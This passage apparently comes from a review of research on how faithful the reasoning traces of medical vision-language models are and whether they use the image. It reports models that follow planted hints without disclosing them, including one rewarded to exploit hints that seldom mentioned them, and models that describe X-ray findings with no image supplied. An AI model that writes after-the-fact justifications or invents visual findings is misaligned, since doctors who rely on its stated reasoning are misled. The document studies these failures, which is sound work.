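A probability, like a bare "yes", gives a radiologist nothing to check against the image. VITAL can offer a little more if researchers reattach the two components used in its training, which produce text and a map of the image. On the familiar test sets, the brightest point of the map after the fourth step was inside the correct region 74% of the time. But the text comes from a second language model that learned to write explanations in the style of GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues warn that neither the text nor the map faithfully represents how VITAL reached its decision.

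## Whether the stated reasoning decides the answer

A second model writes VITAL's explanation, so there is little reason to expect it to show how VITAL reached its answer. An answer doesn't necessarily depend on an ordinary reasoning trace either, though such a trace looks more trustworthy because the same model writes it before the answer. The model may already be bound to answer "yes" when it starts the trace, and then write the reasons that usually go with that answer. Most research on this faithfulness problem studies language models that answer questions without images.

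### Planted hints and altered traces

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023). The prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples with the options reordered so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models answered differently without the pattern, so it was one cause of their answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. The explanations instead supported whichever option the model had picked, including wrong ones.

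Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the trace instead of the question. They used a large Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one case, the trace clearly decided the answer. The question stated that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four (0.30 × 0.24). When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model worked out 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

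Lanham and colleagues found that a language model's stated reasoning often didn't decide its answer. The model's answers with and without its full reasoning trace differed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without a trace, the model scored only 28% on the algebra but between 82% and 96% on the science, so there was little room for a trace to change its science answers. A smaller model relied on its traces more than the large one on seven of the eight question sets, probably because it could answer fewer questions immediately. Replacing the traces with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no trace, and rewording them did little harm. When a trace helped, this was apparently because of its content, not the extra computation or some code hidden in the wording.

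In 2025, Anthropic gave hints to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata containing an answer. When the models used the hint, Claude mentioned it in 25% of its reasoning traces and R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

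Anthropic then rewarded a model for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces. In Anthropic's example, an exam question about what raises the risk of cancer, the model argues at length for fish, although the right answer is obesity.

More recent open models mention hints more often, but mostly in their thinking, which a user may not read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 of these models and 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. The thinking mentioned the hint in almost 88% of cases. In 55.4% of all cases, the model mentioned it in the thinking but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned it in neither. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93%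 of its thinking traces and in none of its answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B come from keyword matching, which can count a passing mention, so they are only a rough guide. A medical product that hides the thinking and shows the doctor only a short explanation could remove the only mention of what influenced the model.

Hospital software wouldn't normally contain planted hints, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites research that found models also justified answers after the fact on ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models. Clinical requests can also contain something close to a hint, such as "?pneumonia" on an X-ray request form.

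### The same tests on medical exam questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Putting the correct answer at B in three worked examples, much as Turpin and colleagues had done, hardly affected these newer models. Telling them outright that a wrong option was correct had a large effect. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the statement in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. Even if a model might reasonably treat the statement as an instruction from the user, that doesn't explain why it would present the answer as its own medical conclusion.

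Another of their experiments is weaker than it sounds because it removed clues from the question rather than steps from the reasoning. They report that only about 10% of reasoning steps changed the answer when removed. Each step had to quote a phrase from the question, and the researchers tested the step by blanking out that phrase and asking the question again. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The diagnosis is a rare disorder called Chediak–Higashi syndrome, which would still be the best answer if the silver hair were missing. A doctor whose reasoning relied on all four clues would also give the same answer without one of them.

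Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, yet the accuracy of all three models fell slightly. Both can be true because they calculated the improvement rate only over questions the model had first got wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight of these. A high rate among eight questions can still mean fewer changed answers than a low rate among the other 92.

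### Why a convincing trace need not report its cause

One theoretical reason not to trust reasoning traces is that training favours text that resembles the examples or earns a reward, without checking whether the trace matches the computation that produced the answer. In medicine, the examples are often justifications written by an AI model that had already been given the correct diagnosis.

The next premise is that an answer can be fixed before the model writes any of the trace. A language model does much of its computation in parallel. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network used something like a stored table of rough sums, while others calculated more exactly. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its written explanation was that it added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school. In Nourbakhsh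 and colleagues' tests on medical images, a simple classifier could often pick the right option from a model's hidden state before the model had written a word.

If the answer is already fixed and the trace only has to be likely, the model will tend to write the usual justification for that answer. In the earlier chest drain example, it might describe a thin white line whether it had detected the line or only the drain. The trace would be equally convincing either way, so how convincing it is would hardly help the reader work out which one the model had detected.

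The argument shows that traces can be unfaithful, but not how often they are. Its second premise was false for many of Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, where the model needed the intermediate results. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its trace to solve hard tasks, and they object mainly to researchers assuming this without testing it. Of 35 medical AI papers they classified, 14 (40%) had methods or safety arguments that depend on traces being faithful, compared with 21.7% of all 1,000 papers across fields.

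### What an omitted hint does and doesn't show

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a reasoning trace can leave out a hint and still help determine the answer. The omission may only mean that the trace is incomplete, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network.

They tested this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, where x is the original question and c is the trace the model wrote for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint added and cₕ the trace the model writes after reading the hint. Then

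direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

effect through the trace = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises it to 35%, a direct effect of 25 points. Using the original question with the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, an effect of 40 points through the trace.

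Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects in three small language models on three sets of general questions, using traces that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect through the trace was clearly different from zero in every combination of model and question set. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through the traces, even though they didn't mention the hint.

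They also had each model answer repeatedly. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor was close to 90%, and they take this as a sign that most traces that omit the professor are incomplete rather than false. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its traces would also do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, and a doctor usually reads one trace. When the hint was metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance that the small models would mention it.

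The reply rebuts the claim that a reasoning trace has no effect on the answer if it leaves something out. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why the model chose a diagnosis. If a note on the request form leads a model to write four sentences in favour of pneumonia, and those sentences lead it to answer "pneumonia", the sentences affected the answer. But the reader still can't tell that the model would have written different sentences without the note.

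There is also a simpler way for a trace to affect the answer, which is to contain it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 everyday photographs with recoloured objects, along with cues that endorsed a wrong answer. They then supplied different text for the model to continue from:

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
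|---|---|
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Its reasoning from the same photograph without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from that cue-free reasoning | 38 |
| The cue-free reasoning with the answer removed | 1 |

The answer alone worked better than the reasoning and the answer together. The reasoning with the answer removed was nearly useless, but the remaining text was mostly generic, and more informative descriptions might have worked better. Some of the effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured could also come from conclusions stated in the traces.

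### Naming a cue while following it

Rahimiakbar and colleagues used coloured polygons to test whether mentioning a cue is a good sign, if omitting it is a bad one. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified an eight-sided shape as purple. After the researchers added marks to the image indicating that the answer was red, the model answered red and didn't mention the marks.

They tested the model on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. When misleading marks were added to the image, it chose the wrong answer the marks suggested in 44 scenes, and in 40 of these it mentioned no cue. When a misleading sentence accompanied the marks, the errors rose to 49, but it failed to mention any cue in only six of them. Measuring only how often the model failed to mention a cue would therefore show a large improvement, even though its answers were slightly worse. In 35 of the 49 errors,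 it mentioned the sentence but not the marks, so explanations that mentioned a cue were often incomplete.

On 40 polygon scenes, asking the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced silent errors from six to zero, but the total number of errors stayed at 39. Disclosure still has some value because a doctor might be able to discount an answer that openly relies on a cue, but it doesn't show that the answer wasn't influenced by the cue.

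More recent closed models varied greatly from task to task. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. It did not follow them on any of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. These samples are small, but they suggest that how often a model mentions the cues it follows on one kind of image is a poor predictor of how often it will on another.

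### Planted cues on chest X-rays

Moll and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to chest X-rays. According to *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026), they added one of three cues to a question: a fake radiologist's opinion, the leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. They then checked whether the trace mentioned the cue. They also scored the traces on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether a trace credits what actually influenced the answer) and whether the model expressed a suitable degree of confidence.

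Such scoring requires judgment about, for example, whether a model that writes "as noted, there is a left pneumothorax" is crediting the fake radiologist. Moll and colleagues therefore validated their automated scoring with four board-certified radiologists, a check that most research of this kind lacks.

The written cues altered the explanations more than the visual ones did. Moll and colleagues also found that accuracy was not a reliable guide to explanation quality. A leaked answer can produce this mismatch. If the leak is correct and the model copies it, accuracy rises, but a trace that credits a thin white line instead of the leak scores badly on attribution. A hospital that compared two models only by accuracy could easily choose the one with less faithful explanations.

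### Changing one detail in the model's own reasoning

A planted cue tests whether an outside influence appears in the trace. Bhowal and Mahanta instead tested whether the trace affects the answer, by changing one clinical detail in the trace and leaving the image alone. They used two fairly small medical models, LLaVA-Med and Google's MedGemma-4B, on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each. Their main results come from the roughly 520 closed-ended questions in each sample, most of which have yes/no answers.

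In an invented example of the procedure with a left-right edit, the model receives an X-ray and the question "Is the pneumothorax on the left side?" It writes "Air separates the left lung from the chest wall" and answers "yes".

1. GPT-4o-mini changes "left" to "right" and leaves the rest as it was. It also records the answer that the new sentence implies, which is "no".
2. The researchers keep the question only if this implied answer differs from what the model says when it receives the unedited sentence. If the question had been "Is there a pneumothorax?", both versions would imply "yes" and the edit would test nothing.
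3. In one version of the test, the model receives the original prompt with the edited sentence already in place as its own reasoning, and writes only the answer.
4. In the other version, the sentence appears in a new prompt as outside evidence, with an instruction to base the answer only on that evidence.
5. If the model answers "no", it has followed the edit. If it still answers "yes", it hasn't.

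The table shows how often the models followed the edit, in per cent of eligible questions.

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, outside evidence | LLaVA-Med, own text | MedGemma, outside evidence | MedGemma, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 33.3 | 73.5 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| Presence or absence | 42.4 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Size | 17.5 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Location | 28.6 | 54.5 | 47.2 | 42.1 |
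| Density | 23.5 | 47.1 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| Left or right | 3.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |

Both models followed the text more often when it was presented as their own reasoning than when it was presented as outside evidence. The difference was very large for LLaVA-Med and small for MedGemma. The instructions can't explain it, because the prompt for the outside evidence told the model to rely only on the text, while the original prompt told it to reason only from the image. Instability doesn't explain it either, since only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's changed when the researchers reworded the models' own traces without changing any clinical facts.

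LLaVA-Med followed five of 29 left-right edits (17.2%), so in the example above it would probably still answer "yes". MedGemma followed 18 of 38. MedGemma followed changes of density and location even less often when they were made in its own text, so Bhowal and Mahanta aren't quite right to describe left-right edits as the least followed kind in both models and both versions of the test. The low rates for left and right are still worrying, because a doctor who acts on the wrong side can cause serious harm. A radiologist might read "right" in the trace while the model's answer depends on "left".

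Some of these failures may be errors by GPT-4o-mini. It had to produce an edit that changed the answer, and if the question didn't mention a side, it may have swapped the sides and wrongly listed a different answer as implied. No doctor checked the implied answers. Bhowal and Mahanta argue that such errors mostly cancel out when they compare the two versions of the test, which is reasonable, but the errors would still affect the percentages for each version. The edits may also have been larger than intended, because the researchers preferred edited traces that shared less than 75% of their words with the original. Changing one word in a ten-word sentence leaves an overlap of about 82%.

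### How much the edited traces explain

The high rates overstate how much these models reason in their traces. LLaVA-Med's traces averaged 10.7 words, and one reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question was whether the heart was enlarged, that sentence already answers it. A model that then answers "yes" is only being consistent with what it just wrote, much as Qwen2.5-VL was when it followed a supplied answer. Edits that changed whether a finding was present or absent, which tend to settle a yes/no question, made up about 59% of LLaVA-Med's eligible edits and 42% of MedGemma's. On the other edits, LLaVA-Med followed its altered text only 55% of the time and MedGemma only 52%.

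An answer can follow the trace and still have a cause that the trace omits, such as the chest drain. The drain might lead a model to write that there is a white line. If a researcher then changes that sentence to say there is no line, the model may well switch from "yes" to "no". Bhowal and Mahanta's test would count the trace as faithful, even though the model might never have mentioned a line if the drain had been absent. A thorough check would also require erasing the drain from the image.

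The cases in which the models ignored the edit are just as easy to misread. If the original detail was true, the edited one is false, and a model that checks the image again and rejects it gives a better answer, even though its trace becomes a worse guide to that answer. Zhang's experiments with overlapping shapes show the danger of following the trace without checking it, since open models almost never recovered from their own wrong statements.

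The image doesn't seem to be the main reason for the resistance, though. Bhowal and Mahanta replaced it with a plain grey picture in the version with outside evidence. MedGemma then kept its original answer in about 32% of cases, compared with 44% when it had the image, and LLaVA-Med in about 61%, compared with 64%. Without an image to contradict the text, these answers must have come from something else, such as the wording of the question or a tendency to answer "yes". They didn't try the grey picture in the version with the edited sentence in the model's own text, where the image might matter more.

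Models can also contradict their own unedited reasoning. On an exam question reported in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical language model wrote that tuberculosis was "rare in children" and then chose tuberculosis, although it had correctly chosen candidiasis, a yeast infection, when answering directly. A careful reader can catch a contradiction like this, but can't tell from the text when the written reasoning and the answer agree but have different causes.

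A false detail in the trace can therefore make these two models give a wrong answer. When the text was presented as outside evidence, editing it overturned 86 of the 265 yes/no answers that LLaVA-Med had got right with its unedited text, and 172 of MedGemma's 374. The models would probably lose more correct answers if the edits were in their own reasoning, because they followed those edits more often. But even in that condition, LLaVA-Med kept its answer in 24% of cases and MedGemma in 38%, so a radiologist who finds that every statement in a trace is true has still not checked everything that produced the answer.

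The difference between the two versions of the test also matters when a doctor tries to correct a model. A radiologist who types "the air is on the right" into a chat supplies outside evidence, which LLaVA-Med followed about a third of the time. The correction would probably have more effect if the software let the radiologist edit the sentence in the model's own trace and then generated the answer again. Reminding the model of its earlier statement wouldn't have the same effect. When Bhowal and Mahanta labelled the edited text "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med followed it only 16% of the time, less than half as often as when they labelled it "Evidence". MedGemma followed it about equally often with either label, so developers would need to test how their own model responds to corrections.

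## Whether the stated reasoning describes the image

A reasoning trace can determine a model's answer and still describe something that isn't in the image. In Bhowal and Mahanta's tests, LLaVA-Med usually changed its answer to match edits to its own reasoning. So once it has written that a thin white line runs along the chest wall, it will probably diagnose a pneumothorax whether or not the X-ray shows a line. To expose this kind of error, researchers have to change the image rather than the text, and check whether the description and the answer change with it.

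Suppose a model describes a white line at the top of the left lung as a sign of pneumothorax. If it still describes the line after researchers remove the X-ray, the description didn't come from the image. Researchers can also cover only the top of the left lung. They can then compare the result with covering an area of the same size elsewhere, because a black rectangle may change answers by itself. Or they can swap in another patient's X-ray, which keeps the input looking normal. This test is informative only if they know whether the other patient also has a pneumothorax.

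Most such experiments record only the answers, as Wu and colleagues did with their blurred and black images.

### Measuring how much the answer depends on the image

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) measured both answers and descriptions. They asked each question with its own image, with a plain grey image, and with another image picked at random from the same question set.

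Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right with the correct images and 45 right with the swapped ones, and 40 of its answers change. In 70 of its traces, it describes a specific visual feature that the question didn't mention, such as "an irregular mass in the upper lobe". In 42 of those 70, the answer stays the same after the swap.

- The visual reliance score is the accuracy with the correct images minus the accuracy with the swapped ones: 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.
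- Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change: 40/100, or 40%.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of all responses that contain a new visual description but keep the same answer: 42/100, or 42%. Among the responses with a description, the share is 42/70, or 60%.

Zafar and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. One version was the original model. The other two were trained further with reinforcement learning, one on about 23,000 medical questions without images and the other on image questions from PMC-VQA.

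| Version | Accuracy (%) | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity (%) | Hallucinated visual reasoning (%) | Same answer, among traces with a description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 0.127 | 48.2 | 38 | 54.5 |
| Text training | 56.2 | 0.105 | 50.0 | 40 | 53.4 |
| Image training | 58.8 | 0.100 | 39.8 | 43 | 60.9 |

(Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* gives the 38% to 43% as a share of the visual claims, but it is a share of all responses.)

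Image training raised accuracy slightly and made the answers less likely to change with the image. Zafar and colleagues conclude that 60.2% of the image-trained version's answers ignored the image entirely. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can use the image and still give the same answer when the image is swapped. If the question is whether there is a pneumothorax, and 90% of the images in the set show none, a model that read every image correctly would still answer "no" after 90% of random swaps. If it also described each healthy lung correctly, the measure would count those descriptions as hallucinated.

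The VQA-RAD results show why the two measures can disagree. Image training lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the visual reliance score from 0.09 to 0.17. Zafar and colleagues attribute the higher score to better use of text patterns, but a model that used only text would give the same answer with either image and score zero. A score of 0.17 means that, on the 100 questions, 17 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Only 29 of the trained version's answers changed in total, so at most six can have gone from wrong to right, compared with up to 17 for the original version. The score may have risen simply because the trained version interpreted images more consistently.

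PMC-VQA provides clearer evidence of text shortcuts. The original model scored 50% with the correct images and, with the wrong ones, the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After image training on this dataset, accuracy rose by seven points to 57% with the correct images and by 19 points to 44% with the wrong ones, so the model must have learned clues in the questions or options.

In one example, the question was whether the liver was normal, and the swap replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The image-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray is the wrong test for this and that it couldn't be sure. The text-trained version also wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but it then described a liver of normal size and shape and concluded that the liver was normal.

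### Rewarding answers that change with the image

In July 2026, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tried to train this dependence into the same base model. For each training question, they found a very similar image with a different correct answer. The reward was

1 if the answer is right + 0.5 if the answer changes when the similar image replaces the original.

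The resulting model, CORAL, scored 63.3% on the 400 questions, compared with 56.5% for the original model, a gain of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. The paper calls this share the visual hallucination rate, but CORAL writes no reasoning trace, so the drop doesn't show that its descriptions became more truthful.

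The visual reliance score rose from 0.128 to 0.165, which could be chance. The share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 51.8% to 69.8%, the opposite of what the reward was meant to achieve. The July paper calls this share image sensitivity, reversing the March definition. The hallucination rate fell partly because fewer answers changed. In the original model, 48.2% of answers changed, including 14.0% that went from wrong to right. At the same ratio, CORAL's 30.2% of changed answers would give a hallucination rate of 8.8%, which accounts for about five of the eight percentage points by which the rate fell.

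The choice of similar images may explain why the answers didn't become more sensitive. Each image came with its own question, and the "different answer" seems to be the answer to that question. If the answer to a question about heart size is "no", the X-ray may still show a pneumothorax. Some pairs also had a similarity of 1.00, so they were probably the same picture with different questions. In such cases, the reward encouraged the model to change an answer that should have stayed the same.

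The accuracy gain is also hard to attribute to the new reward, because the comparison doesn't include a version trained on the same examples without that reward, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test sets overlap.

### Swapping X-rays with known diagnoses

When X-rays are swapped at random, it is unclear which answers should change. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* with two kinds of swap. One replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had the same label for the finding in question, and the other used an X-ray with the opposite label. A perfect reader would change its answer after every opposite-label swap and never after a same-label swap.

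The researchers asked eight open systems 2,548 yes/no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. Two received only the text, and another, the image classifier RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray. The table shows percentages. Balanced accuracy covers only the questions that require the image, and the last two columns show how many correct answers changed.

| System | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
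|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 |

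(RAD-DINO answered only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present.)

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, though the researchers ran a converted version and didn't check it against the original. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so they didn't follow the diagnosis. The other three vision-language models clearly used the X-rays, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the evidence supported the opposite answer. The swap can't show whether a model that kept its answer ignored the new X-ray or misread it.

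Text-only MedGemma beat two of the models that received the X-ray. It answered "yes" to almost every question about a finding, so it scored 91.8% on a group of 452 cases where the finding was always present. On the questions that require the image, the best vision-language model beat it by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy.

The June 2026 abstract of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* gave more dramatic figures than the revised paper. It covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model came within 5.7 accuracy points of the best vision-language model. In the revised paper, the gap is 14.1 points on the questions that both answered. The abstract also reported that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist. In the revised paper, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on 200 cases, half with the finding and half without,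 and no system scored above 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 30% of Gemma's correct answers, 34% of MedGemma's and 18% of Qwen's. Covering a comparable area elsewhere in the image changed 10%, 15% and 14%, respectively. Covering the marked area therefore changed Qwen's answers only slightly more often than covering another area did.

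A model that kept its answer when the marked box was covered may still have used the X-ray, because evidence of disease often extends beyond the box. Two radiologists who read masked X-rays also kept most of their correct answers, changing 38% and 13% of them. One of the radiologists judged that only half of the boxes in that sample covered the main site of the finding. A model's confidence didn't help show whether it had used the X-ray. Qwen's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 94% for those that didn't.

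### Descriptions with no image at all

Lotfinia and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so their audit provides little evidence about reasoning traces. The most direct evidence that a model can invent its description comes from tests that give it no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 open-ended questions about missing images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that are common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. *CheXthought* (2026) likewise reports that every model described signs of disease every time it was asked to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without being given one.

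The invented findings can be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose a non-existent brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. It sometimes said that the result was normal or that it had no image, but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model based its description on an image. On MedXpertQA's five-option image questions, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 65.5% with them. When images were missing, it generally did worse on the medical questions if it was told so and asked to guess than if it answered as though it had the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as though it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. The instruction to guess might also just lead it to work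 through the questions less thoroughly.

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, but guessing inflates this figure. A model that scores 75% on yes/no questions would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. Guessing also affects their proposed remedy, deleting every question that any of three models gets right without the image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA's image questions, but if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 41% with the images, about twice what guessing would yield, so it evidently got useful information from some of the images.

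### Masked skin lesions

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group that built Med-RwR) tested whether MedGemma-4B would decline to give a diagnosis when they covered the lesion in 200 skin photographs. It gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. It made the same mistake with visible lesions, diagnosing a patch of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma and describing a "pearly or waxy" lesion that wasn't in the photograph.

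The researchers then asked the model to describe the lesion's location, type, shape, colour and texture before choosing a diagnosis. With the lesion masked, it now declined to diagnose in 72% of cases, up from 12%. This is probably because a model that has to state a lesion's colour is more likely to write that it can't see a lesion, and it then bases its answer on that sentence.

Asking the models to describe the image first also helped with unmasked photographs. MedGemma's accuracy rose by 8 to 16 points across five datasets, for instance from 16.7% to 24.8% on one with 20 diseases. These gains seem to conflict with the losses that Wu and colleagues found with step-by-step prompts. However, this prompt asked for particular visual features instead of general reasoning. MedGemma's direct answers were also very poor, so any change that stopped it from defaulting to basal cell carcinoma was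 likely to help. InternVL3-4B, a general model, gained only 0.5 and 2.1 points on two of the datasets.

The accuracy of the descriptions is less clear. MedGemma mostly rated its own descriptions four or five out of five, but this is weak evidence because the model had also confidently praised a non-existent pearly lesion. The share of its attention on the image rose from 2.9% to 4.0%, but attention doesn't show what determined the answer, and Wang and colleagues say further experiments would be needed to establish that.

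### Text clues, prior probabilities and forced choices

A model that can read images may still give the same answer without the image, because the question alone may contain enough clues. This is clearly true of many benchmark questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading vision-language models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same benchmark.

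*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, rules out text clues on 121 items that a model can answer only by reading the image. Eight medical models averaged 19.8% on these items, slightly below the 20.4% expected from random guessing. Lotfinia and colleagues controlled for text clues by keeping the question fixed and swapping the X-ray for one with the same or the opposite label. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma changed more answers after opposite-label swaps than after same-label ones. The wording couldn't have caused this difference, but something that accompanies the disease, such as a chest drain, could have.

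A better defence is that doctors also use prior probabilities. If only 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a pneumothorax, "probably not" is a sensible answer before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a faint or ambiguous image shouldn't always overturn it. The random swaps in *Beyond Accuracy* can't distinguish a model that weighs prior probabilities against the image from one that ignores the image. Balanced accuracy can, because a model that relies only on how common a disease is will score 50%, as LLaVA-Med did. Even so, a low prior probability can justify only the answer "no", not the statement "the lung reaches the chest wall" about an X-ray the model never received.

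The format of the question may also make a model more likely to answer. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions about everyday images. In one category, GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time when it had a list of options and 89% of the time when it didn't. The dermatology prompts listed diseases and offered no way to decline, so the 88% partly reflects the prompt. The list can't be the whole explanation, because the describe-first prompt had the same kind of list and the model usually declined. The list also doesn't explain the invented descriptions in *Mirage* and *CheXthought*, which came from open-ended requests, though those requests did imply that there was an image.

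Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave MedGemma an explicit option to abstain and told it to do so when it wasn't confident. They took images that it had diagnosed correctly and confidently, and added increasing noise or blur until its rate of correct, confident answers was no higher than it could get by always giving the same answer. At that point, it still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Because it could have abstained, a forced choice doesn't explain these answers. Some of them may have been reasonable, since some of the images may still have contained useful evidence.

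A model given such an option may not use it sensibly. Ovis, a general model in the same experiment, abstained on every eye photograph and on 98.6% of the VQA-RAD questions, even though the images were undamaged. It would have passed a test that used only masked images. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by offering "none of the above" with every question. This answer is correct when the mammogram is blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photograph, but a model that always picks it will fail on the real mammograms.

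## Whether doctors decide better with reasoning text or with similar cases

A false description does less harm if the doctor checks the image and notices the mistake. But a busy radiologist may not check, or may see a thin white line because the text mentions one. Similar X-rays from earlier patients might be safer or might only waste time. Accuracy scores for the model alone don't measure how either kind of help affects doctors' decisions, so researchers test doctors and software together.

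### How a reader study works

In a reader study, doctors diagnose the same cases with and without help. Sometimes each doctor reads every case twice. This cancels out differences in skill, but a doctor may remember a case or think harder the second time. Researchers can instead randomly assign different kinds of help to different doctors, but this design needs more doctors.

Researchers also have to score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong, because which format does better overall can depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose doctors using format A get 90% of cases right when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong, while doctors using format B get 80% and 55%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, doctors using A get 76% of all cases right and doctors using B get 75%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 62% for A and 70% for B.

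The cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for doctors too, so a low score on those cases doesn't prove that the AI misled the doctors. To measure over-reliance, researchers need the doctors' unaided scores on the same cases, or they have to assign the wrong advice at random.

### Radiologists with a step-by-step explanation

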